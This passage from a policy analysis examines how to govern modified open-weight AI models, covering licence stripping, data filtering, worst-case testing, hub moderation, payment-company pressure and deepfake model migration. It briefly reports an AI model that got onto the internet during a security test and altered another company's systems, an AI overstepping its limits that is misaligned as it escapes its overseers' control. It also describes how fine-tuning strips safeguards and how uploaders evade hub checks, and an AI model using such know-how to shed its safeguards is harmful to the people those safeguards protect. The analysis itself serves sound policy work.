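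The banner data partly support this view. In 2024, 55 percent of websites with Cookiebot's banner let visitors refuse, compared with 27 percent of sites that used no known vendor. But the figure was only 13 percent for Cookies Consent, a free tool that was very popular in 2018. Owners who choose a more elaborate product may also care more about the law, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

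Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners, rather than vendors, drove the improvement in banners. Banners improved in much the same way with and without a vendor, and no major vendor moved all its customers to a lawful design. Templates may still help, because an owner who has decided to comply needs a tool that makes it easy. But the findings show that vendors won't necessarily fix their tools without pressure. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that regulators focus on vendors. Five vendors had about 58 percent of the British market, so correcting their default settings could reach far more small firms than individual cases would.

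### What model cards leave out

A model card is like a privacy policy in that a developer can publish one without testing or changing anything. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| What the documentation included | Share of the 500 models |
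|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-related information | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

The safety figure makes the model cards look more thorough than they are. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, and they note that many safety sections give only a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any test. According to their summary, an earlier study of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues (2024) found notable gaps in the cards' information on limitations and evaluation.

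More popular models did not have more detailed safety documentation. The detail varied mainly by developer, with Meta and Google generally covering more than Alibaba. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it, so someone who fine-tunes Qwen may never learn about it.

Many of the 500 models come from large companies. If companies with legal departments publish model cards with little detail, a hobbyist's short card is weak evidence that she is hiding something. She probably wrote only three lines because she thought nobody would want more.

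### How licence terms disappear

Many model developers also do nothing about licensing. According to *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), 65 percent of models on Hugging Face had no licence. Chae and colleagues' figure implies that only 15 percent of the most downloaded models lacked one, so missing licences seem to be much more common among obscure models. Without a licence, other people have no clear permission to use a model, which is rarely what the developer who gave it away intended.

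Even models with a licence label often lack the licence text. MIT and Apache 2.0, two of the most common licences, let people do almost anything with a work as long as they pass on the licence text and any copyright notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with such licences. They found that 95.8 percent lacked the full text and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Among 16,408 GitHub applications that build on such models, 74.2 percent had both.

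Jewitt and colleagues think the difference may arise because GitHub projects conventionally include a separate licence file, whereas on Hugging Face the uploader adds a label to the model card. Well-known organisations did no better, as only 7 of their 462 models and datasets were complete. An uploader gains nothing by leaving out a page of standard text, so the omission looks like ignorance or habit.

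Developers who replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one are harder to excuse. Laufer and colleagues found a pattern in how licences changed between parent models and their derivatives. They could rank the licences so that 84 percent of changes ran in one direction, and seven of the first eight licences in that ranking were commercial or otherwise restrictive. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, restricts sexually explicit uses. If someone relabels a Gemma derivative as MIT, the next developer won't see that restriction.

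Developers also often fail to comply fully with model licences when they build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 GitHub projects and reported a licence conflict in 35.5 percent of the links between a model and a project. Licences written specially for AI models, which often restrict how a model can be used, were kept in only 0.4 percent of cases.

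That 35.5 percent depends heavily on how the licences are interpreted. Only 3.2 percent of the same links conflict under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were designed for ordinary software. Many AI licences let developers put their own code under another licence if they include the model's terms. Some projects may contain only the model's name and a command to download it, and whether publishing such code counts as distributing the model is debatable. The study is better evidence that projects leave out the models' use restrictions than that a third of developers break the law.

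### Evasion or ignorance?

Whether a compliance gap is evasion depends on what the developer knew, which is usually impossible to tell from a website or model page. Two useful clues are what the developer gains from the gap and how much effort it took to create. When a website records consent after a user refuses, its owner gets data to sell, but the cause could be a programming error. Degeling and colleagues found a clearer case on the website of a large American television network, which had classified Google's advertising cookies as "necessary" so that they needed no consent.

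Relabelling a Gemma model as MIT may be deliberate or careless. The new label makes the model more attractive to users, and someone had to choose it. But a developer who picks MIT for every project out of habit would produce the same one-way pattern. In 86.4 percent of the conflicts in the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues could suggest another licence that respected the original terms. Those developers could have complied by choosing that licence, which makes carelessness more likely than a deliberate decision to break the terms. Jewitt and colleagues suggest convenience, limited awareness and platform defaults as causes, but they did not ask the developers.

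A hub could run an inexpensive experiment to find out whether uploaders know when their licence conflicts with the parent model's. It would write to a random sample of uploaders with conflicting licences and count how many correct them. Those who fix the label within a week probably hadn't known about the conflict, although some might only be afraid of losing their account. Those who ignore several messages need something stronger than guidance.

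The table matches each shortcut under the GDPR with its closest equivalent among model developers.

| Shortcut under the GDPR | Likely equivalent for models | Observed or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or generated privacy policy | Model card copied from the parent model, or filled with stock warnings | Stock warnings observed; copying inferred |
| Vendor's banner left on faulty settings | Licence label without the licence text | Observed, in 95.8% of permissively labelled models |
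| Recording consent despite a refusal | Dropping the parent model's licence terms | Observed; motive unknown |
| Blocking European visitors | Licence or download page that excludes a region | Observed among large companies; inferred for small developers |
| Handing the problem to a larger platform | Relying on a hub's or host's checks | Inferred |
| Doing nothing | No licence or card, or an anonymous re-upload | Missing licences observed; re-uploading to avoid a rule inferred |

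Some large developers exclude whole regions from their model licences. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU, and Tencent has excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the licences of several of its models. Small developers could easily copy such a clause, and California's new marking duty gives them a reason to exclude California. But the clause wouldn't stop Californians from downloading the model, so it might not protect the developer.

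Small firms had no good equivalent to anonymous re-uploading under the GDPR, because a shop that moved its website to a new address under a false name would lose its customers. The hobbyist has no customers, so if a hub removed her adapter or asked her to fix its licence, she could upload the same file under another pseudonym that evening. It would look like ordinary repackaging in the hub's statistics.

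## Can upstream developers be made responsible for what others do with their models?

A government that regulates upstream developers deals with far fewer organisations than one that regulates the people who modify their models, and the biggest have lawyers and safety staff. Alibaba can't release its next Qwen model anonymously, whereas a hobbyist whose adapter is deleted can put it back online under another name. One intervention can also cover every copy of a new model, because everyone who modifies the model starts from whatever Alibaba built into its weights.

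Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to regulate upstream developers to reduce the risks of modification. They list seven duties that a law could impose, but concede that many would be impractical for open models. The table sorts the duties by how much of each remains practical once the weights are public.

| Duty | Example | What remains after release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check whether likely modifications would make the model dangerous | All of it, because the developer tests beforehand |
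| Safety margins | Apply a stricter limit to allow for later improvements | All of it |
| Information sharing | Publish the model's abilities and limits | Most of it, if modifiers read it and pass it on |
| Licences | Forbid changes that weaken safeguards | The right to object, but few ways to find out |
| Modification limits | Block fine-tuning above 10% of the original training compute | Only the resistance that training can build into the weights |
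| Monitoring | Watch for fine-tuning on weapons data and cut off access | Almost nothing |
| Customer vetting | Refuse people who have broken the rules before | Nothing |

The last three duties work only if modifiers have to use the developer's servers, and someone with a downloaded copy doesn't have to. Williams and colleagues compare vetting to the EU's rules on chemicals that can be made into explosives, which require sellers to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. Those rules work partly because buyers use the chemicals up, but a single approved customer could copy a model for everyone else.

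Information sharing is a more promising approach. American makers of food additives must give food producers directions for safe use, and an upstream developer could similarly explain which kinds of fine-tuning tend to weaken its model's safeguards. That would help the tenancy firm, though it wouldn't stop anyone with bad intentions.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, and fine-tuning can undo that. An alternative is to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents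 with a keyword list, then used a small language model to determine which ones to remove.

The filtered models performed about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training on the missing subject. UK AISI describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against such retraining as defences that developers add after training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute needed for filtering at less than 1 percent of that used to train the model, although the filter also removed many harmless documents.

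This safeguard suits small developers because they don't have to do anything to keep it. The tenancy firm can't restore a model's knowledge of pathogens by training it on questions about deposits.

But filtering has limits. O'Brien's models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or paper, so a model with web search could retrieve some of the information that was filtered out of its training data. The leading open models are also much larger than O'Brien's, which had 6.9 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filters. OpenAI's researchers found that one version of filtering did not work on its open-weight model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but companies publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them.

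Filtering also seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field. It does little for general habits such as refusing harmful requests, so it would not prevent the accidental losses that Qi and Fraser measured. It is also hard to apply to hacking, because defending networks takes much of the same knowledge as attacking them.

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. Developers can leave sexual images out of the training data, as Stability AI did in 2022 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and within weeks the company released a version with a looser filter. An upstream safeguard also only helps if people choose the model that has it, and anyone who disliked the filter could keep using the previous model.

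### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have also tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a harmful ability. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

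That figure is low compared with the tenancy firm's training, in which ten passes through 5,000 old exchanges, at 16 exchanges per step, take about 3,100 steps. Training on harmless text should damage safeguards less per step than a deliberate attempt to remove them, but the comparison gives little reason to think current methods would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

Better methods may not deter determined people either. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but researchers don't yet know how much it slows anyone down.

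### Testing for the worst case

Since people can remove a model's safeguards, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested this by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking. The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. They were at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI gave these results as one of its reasons for releasing the weights.

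As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. UK AISI's safeguards researchers consider the two most important techniques for managing these risks to be filtering and audits with full access to the weights.

If a new model is judged by comparison with existing open models, ten releases in a row can pass because each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. A fixed limit avoids this, but it needs a safety margin. Suppose a company won't release a model that can reach 60 points on a test of dangerous abilities, and its own researchers get the model to 55. That five-point margin may be too small, because outsiders will have years to find better techniques, and Davidson and colleagues found that cheap improvements can raise performance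 as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

A good worst-case test also covers accidents by small developers. If the most dangerous version that experts can produce is still acceptable, the tenancy firm is unlikely to make a worse one by mistake. But this applies only to the dangers the experts tested. OpenAI's tests covered biology and hacking, so they don't show whether a fine-tuned model would give wrong advice on rent.

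### Releasing in stages

A company can first offer a model through its own servers, where it can watch how people use it and correct mistakes, and publish the weights later. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Removing a dangerous model from a hub slows its spread, and a better replacement may persuade people to switch, but neither deletes existing copies.

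As a middle stage, a company can keep part of the model on its own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it. None of these methods is ready to replace ordinary releases. For example, splitting a model makes it slower, and encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while the tenancy firm's model has 8 billion.

For small developers, a staged release mostly means waiting. A delay of a month or two would do the tenancy firm very little harm, since landlords' notice periods don't change that fast. It would do more harm to start-ups that compete on having the newest model.

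### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalised in July 2025, gives upstream developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release, so the code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to downstream users.

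The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it should use safeguards that can withstand deliberate fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Read strictly, this requirement is very demanding for open-weight models, because refusal training alone would not meet it. A developer would need to filter the training data or show that the model is acceptably safe even without its safeguards. Developers must also protect the weights against theft until they publish them.

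Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, signed the code, while Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

### What licences have achieved

Many upstream developers forbid harmful uses in their licences, but there is little evidence that this has stopped anyone who wanted to cause harm. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Meta could object, but it couldn't take the weights back. The studies of relabelled models and GitHub projects also found that the restrictions tend to disappear as models pass down the supply chain.

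Use restrictions still have some value. A company with a legal department will probably read them, and they give the upstream developer grounds to sue or to ask a hub to remove a model. But making these restrictions compulsory would rule out standard open-source licences, which by definition can't restrict what people use the software for. A power to revoke permission also creates uncertainty for people who have done nothing wrong, as California's licence dispute showed.

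Leading open models have different licences. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, while Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions.

### Foresight, liability and China

Upstream developers can't predict everything that others will do with a model. Alibaba, for example, has no way of knowing that a firm will train Qwen on outdated rent rules. Williams and colleagues accept this, and propose only that developers work out which modifications would raise risks to an unacceptable level and add safeguards where feasible. That seems a reasonable limit. Modifiers have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so any company that releases a new one should expect the same to happen to it.

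Strict liability would go much further, because an upstream developer would have to pay for harm caused by a modified model no matter how careful the developer had been. A company that earns nothing from a free download might face a claim for millions, and the obvious way to avoid this would be to stop publishing weights. If it did, the small developers the rule was meant to spare would lose the models they build on.

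A duty of reasonable care, as in California's vetoed SB 1047, is less severe. A developer that had filtered its training data and tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of its model could use that work in its defence. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that even this duty would discourage open releases, and it could do so if the law doesn't specify which precautions are enough. Victims would also struggle to prove their case, because they rarely know how a company trained its model or whether a modification caused the harm.

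If the law regulates only the original developer, authorities also can't act against someone else who deliberately makes the model more dangerous. Williams and colleagues add that a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

China is the hardest problem for a purely national rule. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. If the United States imposed duties only on American companies, small developers could switch to Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi. Özcan and colleagues point out that even within one country, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

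MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that the United States could require every model on its market, including Chinese ones, to pass a safety review, and then order hubs and cloud companies not to provide models that fail. MacCarthy concedes that some people would still get them, but argues that the same is true of other illegal goods and that a ban would drive such models underground. A ban would probably stop the tenancy firm, which has no reason to look for a banned model. It would be much less effective against a capable attacker, who needs only one copy from abroad. To address this, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow shared interests, such as preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons.

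### The American debate in 2026

An executive order in June 2026 told US agencies to develop a voluntary review of the most advanced models, with government access up to 30 days before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August, which excluded American open-weight models. People familiar with the plan said the government might add these models if they became much more capable. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

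Companies had lobbied hard in the preceding weeks. CyberScoop, a security news site, noted reports that the administration was considering an order to restrict access to Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Microsoft put the final count at more than 270 companies and organisations.

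The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data, and give defenders the same abilities as attackers. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they oppose a ban or premature restrictions, and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Many of them sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, just as Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones.

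Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when a company can withdraw its product, but an open-weight model may be shown to be harmful only after thousands of people have copies. Documented harm from modified models is still scarce, though, and a ban would certainly hurt people who use them for ordinary work. Worst-case testing before release is a compromise between waiting and a ban, because it can produce evidence of danger while the developer can still withhold the model.

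MacCarthy, who also opposes a ban, wants the government's review to include open models for this reason. In one of the examples, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during a security test, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from testing just because anyone will be able to download it.

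Critics reply that such a review is pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but the owner of a closed model can repair it or shut it down. A better answer is that reviewers should test open models without their safeguards, as OpenAI did.

A bill that advanced in Congress in September would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). The same month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

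A government power to block releases could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If weights count as speech, a law that requires permission to publish them would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers their First Amendment status unclear but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

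The administration has moved cautiously on Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight company on its export blacklist for allegedly copying American models. In November, AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that officials were considering making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Without an exemption for small firms, an American version of the tenancy firm would have to disclose that its chatbot runs on Qwen, while Alibaba would have no new duties.

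## Could model hubs, cloud firms and payment companies do the policing?

Small developers are numerous and often use pseudonyms, but they rely on a fairly small number of services. They publish on model hubs, rent processors from cloud companies, and need a payment company to sell anything. A regulator who gets one of these services to change its rules can affect thousands of developers without finding any of them. But each service sees only part of what developers do, and those who dislike its rules can usually go elsewhere.

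| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Files, descriptions, accounts | Downloads from its own site | Other hubs, mirror sites, file sharing |
| Payment company | Which sites take money, and roughly for what | All card payments to a site | Cryptocurrency, or giving models away |
| Cloud company that rents out processors | Customer, payment, hours of use | Access to its machines | A home computer or a foreign provider |
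| Host that runs models for others | Requests and answers | Single requests or whole customers | Running the model at home |
| App store or search engine | Apps and web pages | Installations, visits from searches | Direct links and chat groups |

### How hubs moderate

Hugging Face had no content policy in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, an open model fine-tuned on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online but adding stronger warnings and removing the box that let visitors try it. Staff later blocked all access to the model because they could find no way to limit access to researchers.

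The chief executive's first idea is an example of friction, which makes a model harder to get or use without removing it. A hub can also hide a model from its front page, require an account, or ask for contact details before a download. Hubs generally didn't verify those details, so *Moderating Model Marketplaces* suggests that asking for them may be "friction theatre".

Hugging Face's rules now forbid sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and all sexual content involving minors. But the company has been slow to enforce them. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, cite reports that some models breaking these rules stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasts this record with an article in which the company's executives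 called for an end to deepfake pornography.

Policing is hard for model hubs partly because moderators can't tell what a model is for from its weights. They have to rely on names, tags, descriptions and sample pictures, nearly all of which come from the uploader. In 2023, Civitai promised human review of new pictures from any model marked as depicting a real person. It left the marking to uploaders, so honest ones got the most scrutiny.

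### What EU law requires of hubs

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers websites that host other people's content. A hub isn't liable for an illegal file it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it does. A complaint establishes that knowledge only if it is precise enough for a careful company to recognise the problem without a detailed legal investigation. A complaint about an adapter named after an actress and described as a tool for undressing her would probably meet that test, while a complaint about one with a meaningless name and no description might not.

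The DSA's strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Hugging Face had 13 million registered users worldwide in 2025 and is probably also below the threshold, even though the DSA counts visitors without an account. The law was written for social media, where harm tends to grow with the audience. A model hub can do harm with far fewer users, because each can produce pictures for many other people.

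Smaller hubs must still give EU users reasons for removing their files. They must also offer an internal appeal, unless they have fewer than 50 employees and turnover of at most €10 million. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023.

### The card companies and Civitai

Payment companies changed Civitai's rules faster than any regulator did. In April 2025, pressure from these companies led Civitai to ban depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it.

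That wasn't enough to save Civitai's card payments, and from 23 May users could no longer buy memberships or the site's own currency by card (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month Civitai also announced a ban on all models made to depict real people, citing payment companies and new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Many of its users moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, which restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July under similar pressure (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

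A payment company can police a site because it can cut off all the site's income without proving that anyone broke the law. It has much less power over a site that charges nothing, but it could still reach the individual developers who charge for their work. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found one group behind 668 models that also made models to order and had completed 914 commissions.

### Where the banned models went

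Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted models of real people. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

Wang and colleagues measured this kind of movement across eight hubs. They searched for image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. That definition is broad. About 38 percent were labelled as infringing intellectual property, a category that includes models of cartoon characters, and only 935 as imitating real people.

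Hubs had copied 41 percent of the models from other hubs. The most important copier is CivArchive, a site that preserves models deleted elsewhere and publishes no content rules or removal procedure. A burst of models from Civitai appeared there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. About 12 percent of the models were still accessible after their original hub banned them. Wang and colleagues describe this figure once as a share of all the models and once as a share of CivArchive's alone, so the number could be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,900.

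CivArchive keeps few files itself and mostly links to copies on other sites, including Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 such files on Hugging Face to only 424 accounts. Of the repositories that held them, 80 percent had an empty model card or none, so a moderator who searches descriptions will miss the files in those repositories.

A hub can find exact copies of banned files more easily by calculating a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, for every upload and comparing it with a list of hashes of those files. The comparison takes almost no time, and nobody has to look at a picture. Websites already share such lists to block known images of child abuse. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the method wouldn't stop a careful uploader. But two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files under the same names, which suggests that many archivists don't try to disguise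 their copies.

### Cloud companies and hosts

OctoML, the cloud host that supplied Civitai's images in 2023, knew from its own records that some of them could be classed as child pornography. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML introduced new safeguards after journalists revealed this, and within days dropped Civitai as a customer. Civitai carried on without OctoML, but hosts are still a promising place to intervene because there are few of them. Wang and colleagues found that two companies offered to run 3,930 of the models they had identified.

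A company that only rents out processors knows who pays and for how long, but doesn't normally look at what the customer is computing. Several researchers want such companies to check their customers' identities, as banks do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why identity checks suit large training runs, which involve long jobs and a few identifiable customers. Ordinary use of a finished model produces huge numbers of small, often automated requests, and monitoring them would intrude much further on privacy. For the tenancy firm, this monitoring would mean reading what tenants write about their landlords.

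Requiring cloud firms to report large training jobs wouldn't expose small modifications. A deepfake adapter can be trained on one rented processor in less than four minutes, so a threshold low enough to cover that job would require firms to report nearly every customer.

Identity checks could help the police find a suspect who rented a processor, and they would make it harder for a banned customer to return. They would not affect people who train and run models at home.

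### App stores and search engines

Most people who want a fake nude of a classmate use a "nudify" app or website, which turns an ordinary photograph into a nude, and never download any model weights themselves. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023. Many of these services run on modified open models, so a single adapter may serve many people who don't know it exists.

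App stores can remove nudify apps, and search engines can make the websites harder to find. Apple removed several of these apps in 2024 after journalists found advertisements for them on Instagram. Google reported the same year that changes to its rankings had cut exposure to explicit pictures in searches for sexual fakes by more than 70 percent, but this figure covers finished pictures rather than the tools that make them. Providers can also reach customers through chat groups, and Telegram groups that gave access to these services had at least a million users.

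App store enforcement is the least burdensome kind of intervention for small developers, because hobbyists don't have an app or need one. App stores also have no influence over a hub like Civitai, which people use through a web browser.

### Tracing a model to its parent

When an uploader doesn't name the model an upload was built from, tests can often identify it, for instance by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a modified model remains much more similar to its parent than to an independently trained model. Adapters are harder to trace this way because they contain none of the parent's weights, and their dimensions show only which family of models they fit.

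If the weights aren't available, an investigator can compare outputs. Suppose that unrelated models choose the same next word in about 50 percent of 1,000 test sentences, and that a suspect model agrees with a possible parent in 80 percent. Chance would normally move the result by only two or three points, so a relationship is very likely. Further training weakens the resemblance, and a developer can produce one without copying any weights by training a new model on another model's answers.

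UK AISI compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because they can be useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It gives no accuracy figures, but even a good test would produce many false alarms on a large hub. Suppose 10 of 2,500 uploads in a day derive from a model the hub has banned. A test that finds 90 percent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of other models would flag 9 derivatives and about 25 other models, and somebody would have to check all 34.

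UK AISI says the main obstacle is getting hubs to adopt such tests. Only a hub has all the files and can run a test before an upload becomes public. But hubs would have to pay for the checks and handle disputes, and under California's hosting rule, what they learn could make them liable.

Tracing an adapter to its base model also doesn't show whether the adapter is harmful, since the hobbyist's adapter and one that generates fake nudes of a particular woman may be built on the same one. Tracing would be more useful for spotting disguised copies of a banned model, restoring missing licence terms, or warning developers when someone finds a fault in the model they built on.

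### Export controls

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A case involving closed models shows how disruptive these controls can be. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

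The legal basis is also disputed. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, using a model on a company's servers may not count as receiving the technology, because the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

Published weights offer even less to control. The January 2025 export rule exempted them. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it covered a closed model built on an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. No small developer trains at close to that scale. In June, Chris McGuire told the policy newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing these controls.

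Governments can still control weights before their release, as well as the chips and large computing services needed to train the most powerful models. These controls aren't aimed at small developers, but a licence requirement for publishing weights would be, because uploading a file to a public hub makes it available in nearly every country. A hobbyist couldn't check users' nationality if Anthropic couldn't.

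### Private rules and wrongful removals

When intermediaries enforce rules, they also decide what the rules mean. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that simulated China's president, Xi Jinping, singing, relying on a licence for some of the underlying software that prohibited political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the hub was still hosting similar models of Joe Biden. In 2021 GitHub had apparently refused to remove comparable software worldwide.

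Payment companies are further removed from the people affected. The creator platform Fansly effectively banned furry content, which features animal characters with human traits, because payment companies classed some of it as simulated bestiality (404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*). Two years earlier, 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had reported that Stripe refused to serve the adult industry while processing payments for sites that made sexual fakes. A developer whose model is removed because of such a policy has no contract with the payment company and nobody to appeal to there. If a government informally encouraged the policy, the developer may also have no official decision to challenge in court.

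Even a formal appeal can be hard for an individual to use. In 2020 GitHub removed a popular program for downloading YouTube videos after a complaint from the music industry, then restored it on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to help other developers fight such complaints. But under American copyright law, a developer who disputes a removal must give their name, so the hobbyist could not use her pseudonym to contest the removal of her adapter.

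### Does friction reduce casual misuse?

The strongest evidence that friction fails comes from websites where people share sexual deepfakes, not from model hubs. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened in 2025 when Congress was about to pass the Take It Down Act and MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites, shut down. They used other kinds of pornography on the remaining sites to estimate how activity in those sites' deepfake sections would have developed without these events. People moved to other sites rather than stopping, and both sharing of deepfakes and requests for them increased there, though the size and timing of the increase varied a good deal between sites.

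Civitai's tighter rules of April 2025 don't seem to have discouraged uploaders either. Wang and colleagues found 451 new models of the kinds they studied on the hub that month and 446 in May. But they collected their data later by searching the hubs, so both figures would mostly leave out models that Civitai had deleted by then.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that friction does help, based mainly on Stability AI's filtered image model, Stable Diffusion 2. On Civitai they found 186 sexual models based on it and 37,075 based on the unfiltered first version, about 200 times as many. Their reported ratios imply that the first version also had about 80 times as many ordinary models, so much of the gap reflects the filtered version's general unpopularity. Still, the filtered version had disproportionately few sexual models, although anyone could have fine-tuned the missing ability back in. The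 extra work apparently put many people off, or they just kept using the first version.

Civitai's ban on models of real people may have had a similar effect. Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 35,000 deepfake adapters, nearly all of them on Civitai, and the organised effort to save the banned models put just over 5,000 on Hugging Face. Users may have saved others elsewhere, and the two counts cover different dates, but most of the models probably became harder to find.

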